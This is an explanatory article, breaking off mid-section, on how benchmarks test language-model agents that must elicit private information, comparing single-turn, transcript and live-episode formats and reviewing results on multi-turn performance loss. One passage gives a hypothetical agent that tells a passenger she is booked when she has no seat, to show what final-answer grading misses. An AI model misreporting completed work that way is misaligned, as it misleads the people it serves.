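# Testing AI agents that hold private information: why single-turn and final-answer benchmarks miss competence

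## What is private information, and what counts as an interactive test?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to take actions such as looking up records, filling in forms, and making or cancelling bookings. Researchers test these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Many of the jobs people want to give agents involve someone else, such as a customer, seller or colleague, who has information the agent lacks. The agent may also hold information it should not reveal, such as the lowest price its owner would accept.

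Private information means the facts, preferences or limits that one party to an interaction knows and another does not. An agent that needs the other party's private information has to draw it out, either by asking or by proposing something and seeing how the other party reacts. This is usually called elicitation, and a benchmark can't measure it if the first message already contains every relevant fact. In an interactive test, the agent's own messages and actions change what it sees next, so an agent that never asks for a fact may never learn it.

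### Hidden facts, hidden preferences, hidden limits

A hidden fact is something about the state of the world that only one side can see. Suppose a customer calls the phone company because her mobile data has stopped working, and her phone turns out to be in airplane mode. The support agent can open her account but cannot see the phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around calls like this. The customer may not know the fact either until the agent tells her where to look, but only she can check.

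A hidden preference is what someone wants and how much they want it. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) begins with the example of a traveller booking a conference trip. The traveller would rather avoid layovers, wants to land a day or two early and hopes to check in at the hotel on arrival, and no flight database contains these preferences.

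A hidden limit is the point past which a party walks away. Economists call this a reservation price, which is the least a seller will accept or the most a buyer will pay. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a test of social skill in which models play characters, gives the example of someone selling a BMW for no less than $3,400, a figure the buyer does not see.

In theory, a limit can be treated as an extreme preference. Harsanyi (1967) showed how in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, a founding work on players who know different things in game theory (the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions). He listed three things a player might not know: what outcome a set of choices would produce, how much he or the others value each outcome, and which choices are open to whom. These correspond only loosely to facts, preferences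 and limits. He then argued that all three reduce to ignorance about payoffs. In the theory, a choice that a player cannot make is equivalent to one with a payoff so low that the player would never make it. By that reasoning, the car seller's floor is a preference so strong that the seller would never go below it. The distinction is still useful when designing a test, because an agent that slightly misjudges a preference gets a slightly worse outcome, but the same error about a limit may leave it with no deal.

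Harsanyi also suggested picturing the situation as a lottery, held before play starts, that deals each player a "type", meaning everything the player privately knows, including costs, resources, tastes and beliefs about the others. Each player sees only their own type, but everybody knows the odds of the lottery. Some test designers now run such a lottery, using a program that draws preferences at random and shows each party its own share. Real tests tend to depart from the theory in whether players know the odds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, gives the agent a policy document and some software tools but doesn't tell it how likely each kind of customer is, so the agent has to find out what kind of customer it is dealing with by talking to them.

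People cannot always put their private information into words. Lin and colleagues allow for this in a task where an assistant plans a day out for a user. The user sees only rough descriptions of their own tastes, such as a mild dislike, but gets a score for every itinerary the assistant proposes. The reasoning is that people know how they feel about a plan even when they could not have listed their wishes beforehand. The assistant may therefore learn more from a decent first proposal than from a long questionnaire.

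It also matters who the information is hidden from. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of price negotiation, hides the other side's private state from the agent but not from the evaluator. The evaluator therefore knows what price the other side would have accepted, which a buyer in a real negotiation may never learn, and can calculate how much better the agent could have done.

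### Three families of task

Tasks with private information differ most in how far the parties want the same thing.

In a collaboration, the partners' interests coincide. Lin and colleagues give both partners one shared score, based on the quality of the decision they reach together, so neither gains by withholding information. But the assistant has a database and the user has many preferences, far too much for either to recite in full, so each has to work out which of its information would change the decision.

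In a negotiation, the parties' interests are partly opposed. In an early example, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), pairs of people divided a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each person saw only their own point values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole pool. Suppose the pool is one book, two hats and three balls. Ann gets 6 points for the book, 2 for each hat and nothing for a ball. Ben gets 1 for the book, nothing for a hat and 3 for each ball. If they split the pool without learning each other's values, Ann might take the book, a hat and a ball, and Ben the rest, which gives her 8 points and him 6. If they learn what the other cares about, Ann takes the book and both hats, Ben takes all the balls, and they score 10 and 9. They still conflict over the book, which both want. But most of what they can gain comes from discovering where they don't conflict,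 and to do that each must reveal something, at the risk that the other will exploit it.

When the parties bargain over a single price, the amount at stake, called the surplus, is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's. If the BMW's seller will go down to $3,400 and some buyer would go up to $4,000, the surplus is $600, and the agreed price determines how they divide it. Reservation prices are limits, which are easy to confuse with targets. Zhou and colleagues describe an antique chair on sale for $100, with a buyer whose private goal is to pay $80 and a seller whose private goal is to get $90. Those goals leave room to settle at $85 with both sides mildly disappointed, but if the same numbers were limits, the surplus would be minus $10 and no deal would be possible.

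In persuasion, one party tries to change what another believes or chooses. The persuader lacks knowledge of the listener. One SOTOPIA task is to get a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. Zhou and colleagues point out that the best approach depends on the partner's character. Someone who values conformity may respond to a remark about good manners, while someone caring may respond better to hearing that the texting hurts.

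This sorting roughly follows an older one from the study of argument. In *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, Walton and Macagno (2007) reproduce a list of six dialogue types, each defined by the situation it starts from. Persuasion starts from conflicting points of view, and negotiation from a conflict of interests combined with a need to cooperate. What benchmark designers call collaboration covers at least two of the others, deliberation (something needs doing) and information-seeking (one person does not know something). Walton and Macagno note that real conversations mix the types and move between them. In one of their examples, a homeowner and a builder disagree over whether the foundations should be two feet deep or five. The sensible owner stops bargaining and asks about building codes and soil, and the negotiation becomes a search for information for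 a while. Assigning each benchmark task to a single type is therefore a simplification, because a good negotiator will often need to persuade, bargain and collaborate in the same conversation.

### One flight change, four tests

The same task can appear in very different kinds of test. For example, a passenger with a basic economy ticket from New York to Seattle might want a different flight. The airline's rules, which come from τ-bench, forbid changing the flights on a basic economy booking but allow the agent to cancel any booking within 24 hours of purchase. This passenger bought her ticket this morning, so the agent can cancel it and book her a new one. She also refuses to leave before 11 a.m., but will mention this only if the agent asks or offers her an earlier flight. One of the simulated customers in τ-bench behaves like this, with instructions to volunteer nothing. The agent can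 find the rules in its policy document and the time of purchase in the airline's database, so only the 11 a.m. limit is private to the passenger.

A single-turn benchmark puts the ticket, the rules, the list of flights and the 11 o'clock limit into one message and grades one reply. The model has to combine a rule with some facts, which can be hard, but it does not have to discover that a limit exists. Sierra, the company behind the τ-bench series, wrote when it announced *𝜏³-Bench* in March 2026 that most agent benchmarks still supply everything upfront. Some of these look more interactive than they are. Yao and colleagues describe earlier benchmarks in which a model works with software tools, but the human speaks only once, at the start, and gives all the information. When the model can take many steps, such a test is interactive with the software but still single-turn with the person.

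The next format is a fixed transcript. The designers cut off a recorded conversation at some point and have the model write the next reply. The conversation has many turns, but none of them depends on what the model writes. Suppose that in the recording an agent offered flights at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., and the passenger said both were too early. A model that continues from there knows about her time limit because another agent happened to uncover it. If the designers cut the recording earlier, the model might correctly ask what time she would like to leave, but nobody would answer, and a grader comparing its question with the recorded reply could well mark it wrong.

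An episode is one complete run of an interactive test, from the first message to the recorded outcome. In a live episode, the passenger replies to the agent, so the agent has to find the limit itself and may offer two unsuitable flights first. The designers still have to decide what to grade. If they grade only the last answer, the test is a final-answer benchmark, whatever came before. Such a test can pass an agent that cancels the old ticket, fails to complete the new booking, and tells the passenger she is all set for the 7 p.m. departure, even though she has no seat. It can also fail an agent that did everything correctly, because conversations in τ-bench often close with a pleasantry, and a last message that only wishes the customer a good trip contains no answer.

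The other choice is to score the bookings rather than the agent's words. The simulator state is the test environment's own record of facts, such as database entries, accepted offers, and positions of objects. State-based scoring uses ordinary code to compute success from that record. For the flight change, the code would check that the old reservation is cancelled and that there is a new one for a suitable flight, paid for with the right method. Yao and colleagues score their episodes mainly by comparing the final database with the one the task calls for. An agent that never learned about the 11 o'clock limit would probably fail this check by booking a flight that is too early.

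### The parts of an interactive test

Every interactive test of this kind has an agent, a counterpart, an environment and a scoring rule.

The agent is the model under test, together with its instructions and tools. The counterpart is whoever plays the other side, which can be a fixed program, another language model or a person. When a language model plays a human user, researchers call it a user simulator. It works from a written instruction, hidden from the agent, that gives the user's identity, wishes and manner. The choice of counterpart affects how hard the test is. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built on negotiation exercises for business students, points out that live negotiation gets harder as the opponent gets stronger, which does not happen with a static list of questions. A negotiation score therefore means little unless the reader knows which opponent the agent faced.

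The environment stores the facts and updates them when either side acts. In *τ²-Bench*, it contains the phone company's records, a mock-up of the customer's phone, and a log of everything that has happened. For example, when the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the user simulator calls a function that changes the setting on the mock phone and returns the phone's new status only to the simulator. The agent learns the new status only if the simulator reports it.

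Both Barres and colleagues and Lin and colleagues describe their tests as decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes. In this model, no player sees the full state *s*. A player takes an action *a*, either a message or a tool call. In the version of Barres and colleagues, a transition function turns the pair (*s*, *a*) into a new state *s′* and an observation *o*, the part of the result that a player sees, and a reward function assigns the state a number between 0 and 1. Private information is whatever in *s* a given player has not yet learned through some *o*.

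Environments also differ in how they handle messages. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the negotiators have one tool for sending messages and separate tools for making and answering offers. An agent can hint that it might lower its price without committing to do so, and the environment records the agreed price, so nobody has to infer it from the conversation.

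The scoring rule turns the finished episode into a number. It can be code that reads the state or a judge model, which is a language model that reads the transcript and grades it. SOTOPIA uses a judge model to grade, among other things, whether a character kept a secret or damaged a friendship.

### A short history

Researchers developed these elements over about nine years. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 human dialogues for their item-splitting game and trained small neural networks to play it. The scoring was already mechanical. Each side reported the deal it thought it had made, and both got zero if the reports differed. In 2023, Lin and colleagues moved from dividing items to making joint decisions, with tasks such as matching reviewers to papers and coordinating flights for a group. SOTOPIA, published the same year, added 90 cooperative, competitive and mixed social scenarios,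 with 40 invented characters who have secrets. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, which covers customer service for shops and airlines, where an agent has to satisfy a customer while following a rulebook. Barres and colleagues gave the simulated customer tools as well in 2025, and Sierra's 2026 release added spoken conversations and a bank's internal documents for the agent to search.

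## Why can a full-information score miss what an agent lacks?

In a full-information condition, a task's designers give the agent the hidden facts at the start, so the score measures what the agent does with them. In most of the jobs described above, the agent has to get the facts first, and whether it does depends on what it says along the way.

### An episode as a decision process

The argument uses two terms in addition to the states and observations of the decision-process model introduced earlier. A history, *h*, is everything the agent has seen, said and done up to some moment. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do next. Lin and colleagues define it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible next message, given what the agent can observe and the messages so far.

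The policy picks the final action, but it also affects which history the agent has in front of it when it acts, because a customer mostly answers the questions she hears. Let *d*(*h*) be how often an agent's own behaviour leads to history *h* by the time it must act, and *q*(*h*) the chance that it then acts correctly. Over many episodes, its average score is

score = Σ *d*(*h*) × *q*(*h*),

where the sum runs over every history that could occur. In a full-information test the designers write a single history themselves, *h\**, which contains every relevant fact, and the score is just *q*(*h\**). The other factor, *d*, has dropped out. An agent could do almost perfectly on *h\** and never reach anything like it in its own conversations.

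Lin and colleagues subtract a penalty for each message from the value of the final decision, so an agent that asks about everything also scores badly. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a general case for testing models with a limited number of turns, arguing that deciding what information to acquire is a core part of intelligence.

### Four abilities

An agent that has only part of the information needs to notice what is missing, get it from others, decide what to disclose, and combine what it has learned to choose the correct action. It can be good at one of these and bad at another.

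The best evidence that noticing missing information and eliciting it are separate abilities comes from software engineering. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model shorten 500 real problem reports from open-source projects, removing much of the detail. They gave coding agents either the full or the shortened report and let them question a simulated user. With strong encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose whether to ask 89% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the reports that were already complete. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of three sets of instructions, although it does about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the ordinary, fully specified benchmark.

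When the researchers made questions compulsory, Qwen 3 Coder turned out to be perfectly able to ask them. It averaged six per report to Claude Sonnet 4's four, and got slightly more information out of the user. So its weakness was in noticing. (These models are all a year or more old, and newer ones may well behave differently.)

An agent also has to choose what to ask about, since some gaps matter more than others. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used 700 underspecified software tasks to estimate how much each category of missing information affects an agent's success.

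What an agent discloses matters whenever it has private information, such as a seller's lowest price. In the persuasion game from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader who tells a strictly rational listener everything always loses. Once an agent has all the facts, it only has to combine them, which is the ability that conventional benchmarks measure.

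The formats described in the previous section differ in which of these abilities they can detect:

| Test format | Noticing | Eliciting | Disclosing | Combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact in one message | No | No | No | Yes |
| One message with a fact left out | Yes, if the grader gives credit for a question | First question only | No | No |
| Fixed transcript | Only at the point where the recording stops | Next question only, with no answer | Next message only | Yes, with facts somebody else elicited |
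| Live episode, last answer graded | Mixed into one score | Mixed into one score | Only if it changes the answer | Mixed into one score |
| Live episode, whole record graded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though an agent that elicits little has little to combine |

### Two agents and four kinds of passenger

Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and four equally common types of passenger contact it. Some want a refund, some prefer a voucher, some need a seat today and some want one tomorrow. Each type needs a different action from the agent.

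Agent A acts correctly 95% of the time when told the passenger's type, but never asks. Agent B acts correctly only 85% of the time when told, but asks two yes/no questions. B first asks whether the passenger still wants to travel. If she does, B asks whether it has to be today. If she doesn't want to travel, B asks whether she would take a voucher. The two answers distinguish four types, assuming she answers truthfully.

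A single-turn test that states the passenger's type ranks A first, 95% to 85%. In a live episode, A has to guess the type. If it books everyone a seat for today, that suits one passenger in four, and A carries out the booking properly 95% of the time, so its success rate is 0.25 × 0.95, or about 24%. This assumes that A's errors, such as a wrong date, never happen to help a passenger. B still scores 85%. If B asked only its first question, it would have to guess between two types and would score 42.5%, so the second question doubles its success rate.

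The reversal depends on the passengers. If nine in ten wanted a seat today, A would guess right often enough to score 85.5% and narrowly beat B. A would also win if more than about 86% of passengers stated their type unprompted. Below that, B is the better agent to deploy, even though A scores higher on the full-information test.

Real models can also change rank when they have to gather the facts themselves. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, broke medical cases into small separate facts and gave them to a simulated patient and a simulated source of test results. A model playing the doctor had up to 16 turns to ask questions, order tests and make a diagnosis. On 200 cases adapted from medical licensing exams, GPT-5-mini beat GLM-4.6 by 92% to 86% when both saw the whole case, but lost by 61% to 72% when they had to gather the facts. The ranking also reversed on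 the skin cases and on one set of rare diseases. On the other two sets, GPT-5-mini lost most of its lead but did not fall behind.

Long and colleagues also measured what share of each case's relevant facts the doctor uncovered. On the exam cases, GPT-5-mini found 33% and GLM-4.6 found 37%. That difference looks too small to explain the whole reversal, unless the extra facts were unusually important. GPT-5 found only 31% but had the best interactive score of the ten models, 78%. A strong reasoner can sometimes do well with fewer facts, so the share of facts uncovered can't replace the final result either.

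### Why fixed transcripts do not repair this

Fixed transcripts have the same problem, because they only replace *h\** in the formula with histories that some other agent's policy produced. If the recorded agent asked the passenger both questions, Agent A sees the answers without asking and scores 95% again. Agent B would have asked both questions itself but gets no credit for that. Neither agent has to deal with the results of its own earlier messages.

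Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractiveWorld*, make the same criticism of video tests. They test assistants for smart glasses, which see what the wearer sees and talk them through a task. Most existing tests use recorded footage, so "whatever the model says, the video remains unchanged". In their test, another model plays a person in a simulated building who can act on the assistant's advice. They also made a static version of the same 120 tasks by stopping each recording just before the assistant had to respond and asking one question about it.

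On the tasks that involve guiding someone step by step, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the eight models on the static version, at 60%. On the live version, it completed 10%, while three other models completed 20%. This result is suggestive, but weaker than it looks, because there were only 20 such tasks and the live difference is between two completed tasks and four. The grading also differed, with a judge model scoring the static answers and code checking the live results. And the static question asked for one instruction, whereas a live task needs a series. An assistant that gets each step right 60% of the time would get through four steps in a row only 13% of the time, even if interaction added no difficulty.

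*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that an agent's own words matter. The researchers ran conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece, then replayed the same user messages with all the model's earlier replies changed to "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now succeeded, and 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed. Shorter histories do not seem to be the reason, since padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference on a subset of 264. Some of the changes are probably noise, because 17 of the 60 single-reply edits that the researchers repeated did not give the same kind of result every time. Still, many models are likely to give a different final answer when a test puts somebody else's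 replies into the history in place of their own.

Even this experiment captures only part of the effect, because a replay holds the user's messages fixed. Li and colleagues point out that a real user might have written something different if the assistant had replied differently.

Recorded conversations are still useful for separately testing an agent's ability to combine information. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first half or three quarters of a dialogue between two people, or everything except the final proposal, and let it continue. When planning a day out, it did better the more human conversation it received. But even with the full discussion, its proposals were much worse than the human ones, so part of its difficulty was combining the information.

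### What the last answer leaves out

A live episode includes the agent's own behaviour, but a test that grades only the final output misses much of it. Suppose two agents each play the BMW seller from the previous section, who will accept $3,400. One tells the buyer this in its second message and sells at $3,400. The other bargains down from $4,000 and ends at the same price because the buyer has no more money. The final answers are identical, but only the first agent leaked a secret, and the leak would have been expensive against a richer buyer. If the final answer is just "sold", it also hides the concessions because it omits the price.

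The score also hides how much of the other person's time the agent used. Wang and colleagues compared the number of actions each assistant required of the simulated person with the number needed under ideal guidance. Claude Fable 5.1 completed more tasks than any other model, but on the tasks it completed for blind or low-vision users, it required 6.75 times as many actions as ideal guidance would have.

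The order of events can matter as much as the end state. In one of these tasks, a blind user is holding a carving knife when a phone rings somewhere. At the end, the knife should be on the counter and the phone in the user's hand. An assistant could reach that state by letting the user search the room while still holding the knife and put it down afterwards, so the designers added a check that the user puts the knife down first.

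A score can also include lucky guesses, which account for all of Agent A's successes in the airline example. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details correctly from its own knowledge, which may have inflated its score when it had no one to ask. Wang and colleagues guard against a related kind of luck by continuing the episode after the assistant reaches the goal, until it declares the task finished or runs out of turns. Otherwise, a model could try one option after another and get credit as soon as one worked.

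### When full information is enough

Full-information tests are cheap because nobody has to build or play the other side. Lin and colleagues found tests with human partners expensive, and frustrating for the people involved. Full-information tests are also less noisy. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) read customer-service conversations from τ-bench in which GPT-4o played both sides, and found that the simulated customers sometimes strayed from their instructions, usually late in the conversation. An agent can then fail because its customer asked for the wrong thing.

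Full-information scores also isolate reasoning, which is often what goes wrong. *InteractBench* (2026) collects 322 competitive-programming problems in which a program must query for key information under a strict limit. Broken query rules and exceeded limits were common, but most failures were ordinary algorithmic errors, so it would mostly be a mistake to attribute a low score to poor questioning.

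Sometimes there is little to elicit. Wang and colleagues have a category of tasks that mostly come down to a single judgement, such as which of two quotes is cheaper. On these tasks, several models scored about as well live as they did on the static version, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher live, 85% to 70%. Li and colleagues found that revealing a task gradually hurt performance least on summarisation. For jobs like these, a full-information test may be all that a developer needs, but it's hard to know this in advance. In the same study, Grok 4.5 had the best score with full information, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost less when the information arrived gradually.

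The most serious objection is that an interactive score can be just as ambiguous as a full-information one. An Agent C that asked the same two questions as B, but acted correctly only 24% of the time once it knew the answers, would get the same score as A in live episodes. The interactive score alone would not show that A needs to learn to ask questions while C needs to learn to do the task.

### Matched conditions

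The way out is to run the same tasks under several conditions that differ only in how the agent can get the hidden facts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use three. The agent gets the full report, or the shortened report with nobody to ask, or the shortened report with a user who knows the rest. For the three airline agents, the results would be:

| Agent | Told the type | Not told, nobody to ask | Not told, can ask |
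|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 24% | 24% |
| B | 85% | 21% | 85% |
| C | 24% | 6% | 24% |

No single column fully distinguishes the agents, but comparing the scores across each row does. A gains nothing from being able to ask. B and C both recover everything they lost, so C's problem is in doing the work itself.

In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 drew almost identical amounts of information from the user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the tasks and Haiku 26.8%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this as a sign that models differ in how well they integrate what they are told. The experiments also tested each model with full information, which makes it possible to check this interpretation. Both models reached roughly 80% of their own full-information scores, so most of the gap could be because Sonnet is the better programmer.

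For a fair comparison, the full version should contain exactly the facts that an agent could elicit, and all conditions should use the same scoring. Long and colleagues checked the first requirement by giving a model either the original case description or their list of separate facts, and the success rates differed by at most 2.5 percentage points. *TurnWise* (2026) uses a milder form of matching. It compares a model's reply in a multi-turn conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single prompt, so that general ability largely cancels out.

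It also helps to run the simulated person with an ideal assistant and with no assistant, as Wang and colleagues did. Their simulated person completed every task with the ideal assistant, so a real assistant's failures are unlikely to be the simulated person's fault. It completed none without an assistant, so a real assistant's successes are unlikely to be the simulated person's own work.

Even a clear difference in scores between conditions does not show what caused it. Moore and colleagues warn that the gap they found could reflect weak planning, poor memory or a mismatch with an unhelpful counterpart. One way to narrow down the cause is to give different parts of the job to different models. Long and colleagues had the small model Qwen2.5-7B question the patient while GPT-5-mini made the diagnosis and pointed out missing evidence. The pair averaged 58% across the five sets of cases, compared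 with 52% when GPT-5-mini did everything and 27% when the roles were reversed. With full information, Qwen2.5-7B solves 61% of the exam cases and GPT-5-mini solves 92%, so a developer going by those scores would have had no reason to choose Qwen2.5-7B to ask the questions.

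## How much do scores fall when the same task arrives through conversation?

Researchers can isolate the effect of conversation by giving a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once spread over several. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) developed a way to do this with existing benchmarks, and most later experiments build on that method.

### Splitting an instruction into pieces

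Their method, sharding, splits a benchmark question into several short statements, or shards, that together contain the same information. In one question, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard contains only the question of how long until Jay is ready for his snowball fight, and each of the others adds one fact.

Each task comes in three versions. The full version is the original question. The joined version lists all the shards in one message. In the sharded version, a user simulator reveals at most one shard per message, and the model replies each time without being told that more is coming. The joined version tests whether rewording the question causes failures. If a model succeeds on it but fails the sharded version, the rewording is probably not the cause.

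Laban and Hayashi sharded 600 instructions of six kinds: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, maths problems, table captions and document summaries. They ran each one ten times with 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total. They report an average score of 90% in a single turn and 65% across turns. Those figures don't match their results table, in which the average model loses 39% of its single-turn score. On the four kinds of task with a right or wrong answer, the table's scores average about 84% for the full version and 49% for the sharded one. The loss is large either way, and rewording explains little of it, because scores on the joined version averaged 95% of those on the full version.

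Every model scored lower in conversation on every kind of task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as large a share of its score as Llama 3.1 8B. In a test that split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already much less reliable with two.

Scores showed no clear drop on one extra task, translation. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and the model could translate each pair as it came, because nothing later changed the earlier sentences. Scores seem to fall when a new fact changes the whole answer.

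### Good runs and bad runs

Because each task ran ten times, Laban and Hayashi could compare a model's good runs with its bad ones. They define a model's aptitude on a task as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From the full version to the sharded one, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. So the models could usually still solve a task on a good run, but they had far more bad runs. (The measure is coarse for pass-or-fail tasks. A task that a model solves in eight runs out of ten gets the same aptitude and the same unreliability as one that it solves in three.)

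Turning down the randomness in the models' output did not fix the unreliability. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points on the full version but still about 30 on the sharded one. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

One likely cause is answering too soon. A model that has been told Jay's target and hourly rate, but not about the melting, may answer that he needs three hours when he needs five. On the code and maths tasks, scores averaged 31% when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, but the models that guessed early later received more facts and could have corrected themselves. Often they seem to have patched the old answer instead. In three of the four task types measured for length, answers grew with each attempt and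 ended up 20% to 300% longer than single-turn ones.

Repeating the facts helps only partly. When the user ended the conversation by restating every shard, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, still below its 91% on the joined version. After the restatement, the model had the same facts as in the joined version, plus a history of its own attempts. The remaining gap is consistent with the replay experiment described earlier, in which blanking out a model's replies fixed about half of its failed conversations.

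### Do newer models still lose?

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. In September 2026, Li and colleagues used the same six kinds of task and measured average losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o. The newer models therefore lost somewhat less. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so the loss depends a good deal on the set-up, and comparing models within one study is safer.

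*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger drop. Its benchmark, Intent-Eval, uses 414 of the original tasks in code, databases, tool calls and maths. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.73% in a single turn and 55.43% across turns. That 36-point loss is almost the same as the 35 or so points in the 2025 table for those four kinds of task. Models may still have improved, because the 2025 experiment counted a conversation as a success if any attempt was correct, whereas Intent-Eval scores only the final response. Its eight models also include some small and old ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

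The drop varies widely by type of task. In code, the gap has nearly closed for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93% when the task arrived through conversation, and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 98% to 95%. In the database tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94% to 43%.

The database results look odd, though, because five of the eight models, despite quite different strengths, got either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks right (42% or 43%). Such a cluster often means that something in the test is limiting scores. Chen and colleagues do not mention a limit, and two results count against a hard one. Gemma 4 26B reached 64% after extra training. In the 2025 experiment, the source of these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95% on the joined version of the database tasks, so the shards generally contain enough information for a correct query. The models may still have failed because of some convention of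 the test that Gemma then learned in training. This is hard to rule out because Intent-Eval has no joined version.

I would be equally careful with the tool calls.

Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest of the eight models on the other three kinds of task but highest on this one, at 56%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 51%. The format requires function calls with no explanation, and training raised Gemma's score from 40% to 83%, so some of the failures may be due to format rather than understanding. Maths is probably a better guide, because the checker needs only a final number. The eight models' average maths score fell from 94% to 64%.

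### When the user changes their mind

Intent-Eval also tests what happens when the user says something that shouldn't matter. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, so the answer is $300. Partway through, the user may ask why the number of bags is important, or may suggest 2 bags and then accept or reject the idea. The answer changes to $150 only if the user accepts it.

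| Condition | What the user adds | Score in one message | Score across turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Neutral | Two questions about a requirement, with no change | – | 51.0% |
| Revised | A proposed change, then acceptance | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Retained | A proposed change, then rejection | 84.2% | 47.4% |

The revised tasks are no harder in themselves, since models scored 90.9% when a single message stated the new version directly. Rejecting a proposal lowered scores more than accepting it, even though a rejection leaves the task unchanged. Rejection lowered scores by 8.1 points across turns and 7.5 points in a single message, so a withdrawn idea in the text is enough to confuse models, even without a conversation.

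Among tasks models solved in the Original condition but failed in the Retained condition, about 60% of the wrong responses contained the rejected content. In one case, the user suggested raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then dropped the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90. The 60% figure may overstate the problem because the check also covers explanations, where a model might mention the rejected value only to dismiss it.

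Accuracy losses build up over a conversation. In four open-weight models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, while four rounds of neutral questions lowered it by 8.1. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.5. Their accuracy on maths problems fell steadily as the user added more details, corrections and changes of goal. This matters for tasks with private information because an agent that finds someone's limit by making proposals accumulates rejections.

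Even the good results in code can drop when the conversation changes slightly. One model in Intent-Eval scored 99% both in a single turn and across turns. Its score fell to 68% when the user asked two neutral questions about the function's name, and to 44% when the user changed the name. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92% and 93% in those two conditions.

### Rewording or conversation?

Rewording matters more when a model has to look things up. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and answer from the passages they find. If the user's phrasing changes, the search may return different passages. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) measured this effect with ten models and seven search methods on 750 questions that require chaining several facts. It scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the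 correct answer.

When each search used everything the user had said so far, the average loss from the full version to the sharded one was 5.1 points, or 11.7% of the score. The joined version divides this loss in two:

full − sharded = (full − joined) + (joined − sharded).

The first bracket is the loss from rewording and the second is the loss from conversation. BM25, a classic keyword search, lost 11.7 points from rewording but regained 5.2 in conversation, apparently because several searches found passages that a single one had missed. HippoRAG, which uses a language model to pick out names before it searches, lost only 1.4 points from rewording and another 3.4 from conversation. BM25 therefore needs better search queries, while most of HippoRAG's loss comes from conversation. A developer who saw only the total losses, 6.5 and 4.8 points, might try the same fix for both.

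Better searching would not solve the whole problem. Handa and Azad also compared pairs of runs in which both the full and the sharded version had found all the necessary passages. The sharded runs still scored 11.6 points lower, so the models were failing to combine facts they had already found.

The losses also varied by model. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best score on both versions but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7. Llama 3.3 70B was 5.1 points ahead of Gemma on the full questions but level with it on the sharded ones. These losses are much smaller than Intent-Eval's, probably in part because Handa and Azad score the best answer in a conversation rather than the last.

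The choice of baseline can determine whether the score falls at all. *SCB* (2026) applies sharding to systems that listen and speak. GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% on the full version, 81.6% on the joined version and 76.6% on the sharded one, which is a drop of 5 points from the joined version but a gain of almost 7 over the full one. The three other commercial systems scored 15.5 to 25.3 points lower on the sharded version than on the joined one.

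### Can training close the gap?

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained two small Qwen models to keep a rolling memory. After each shard, the model rewrites a note of at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At the end, it answers using only the question and the note. The training rewarded only correct final answers, so the models had to learn for themselves what to write down.

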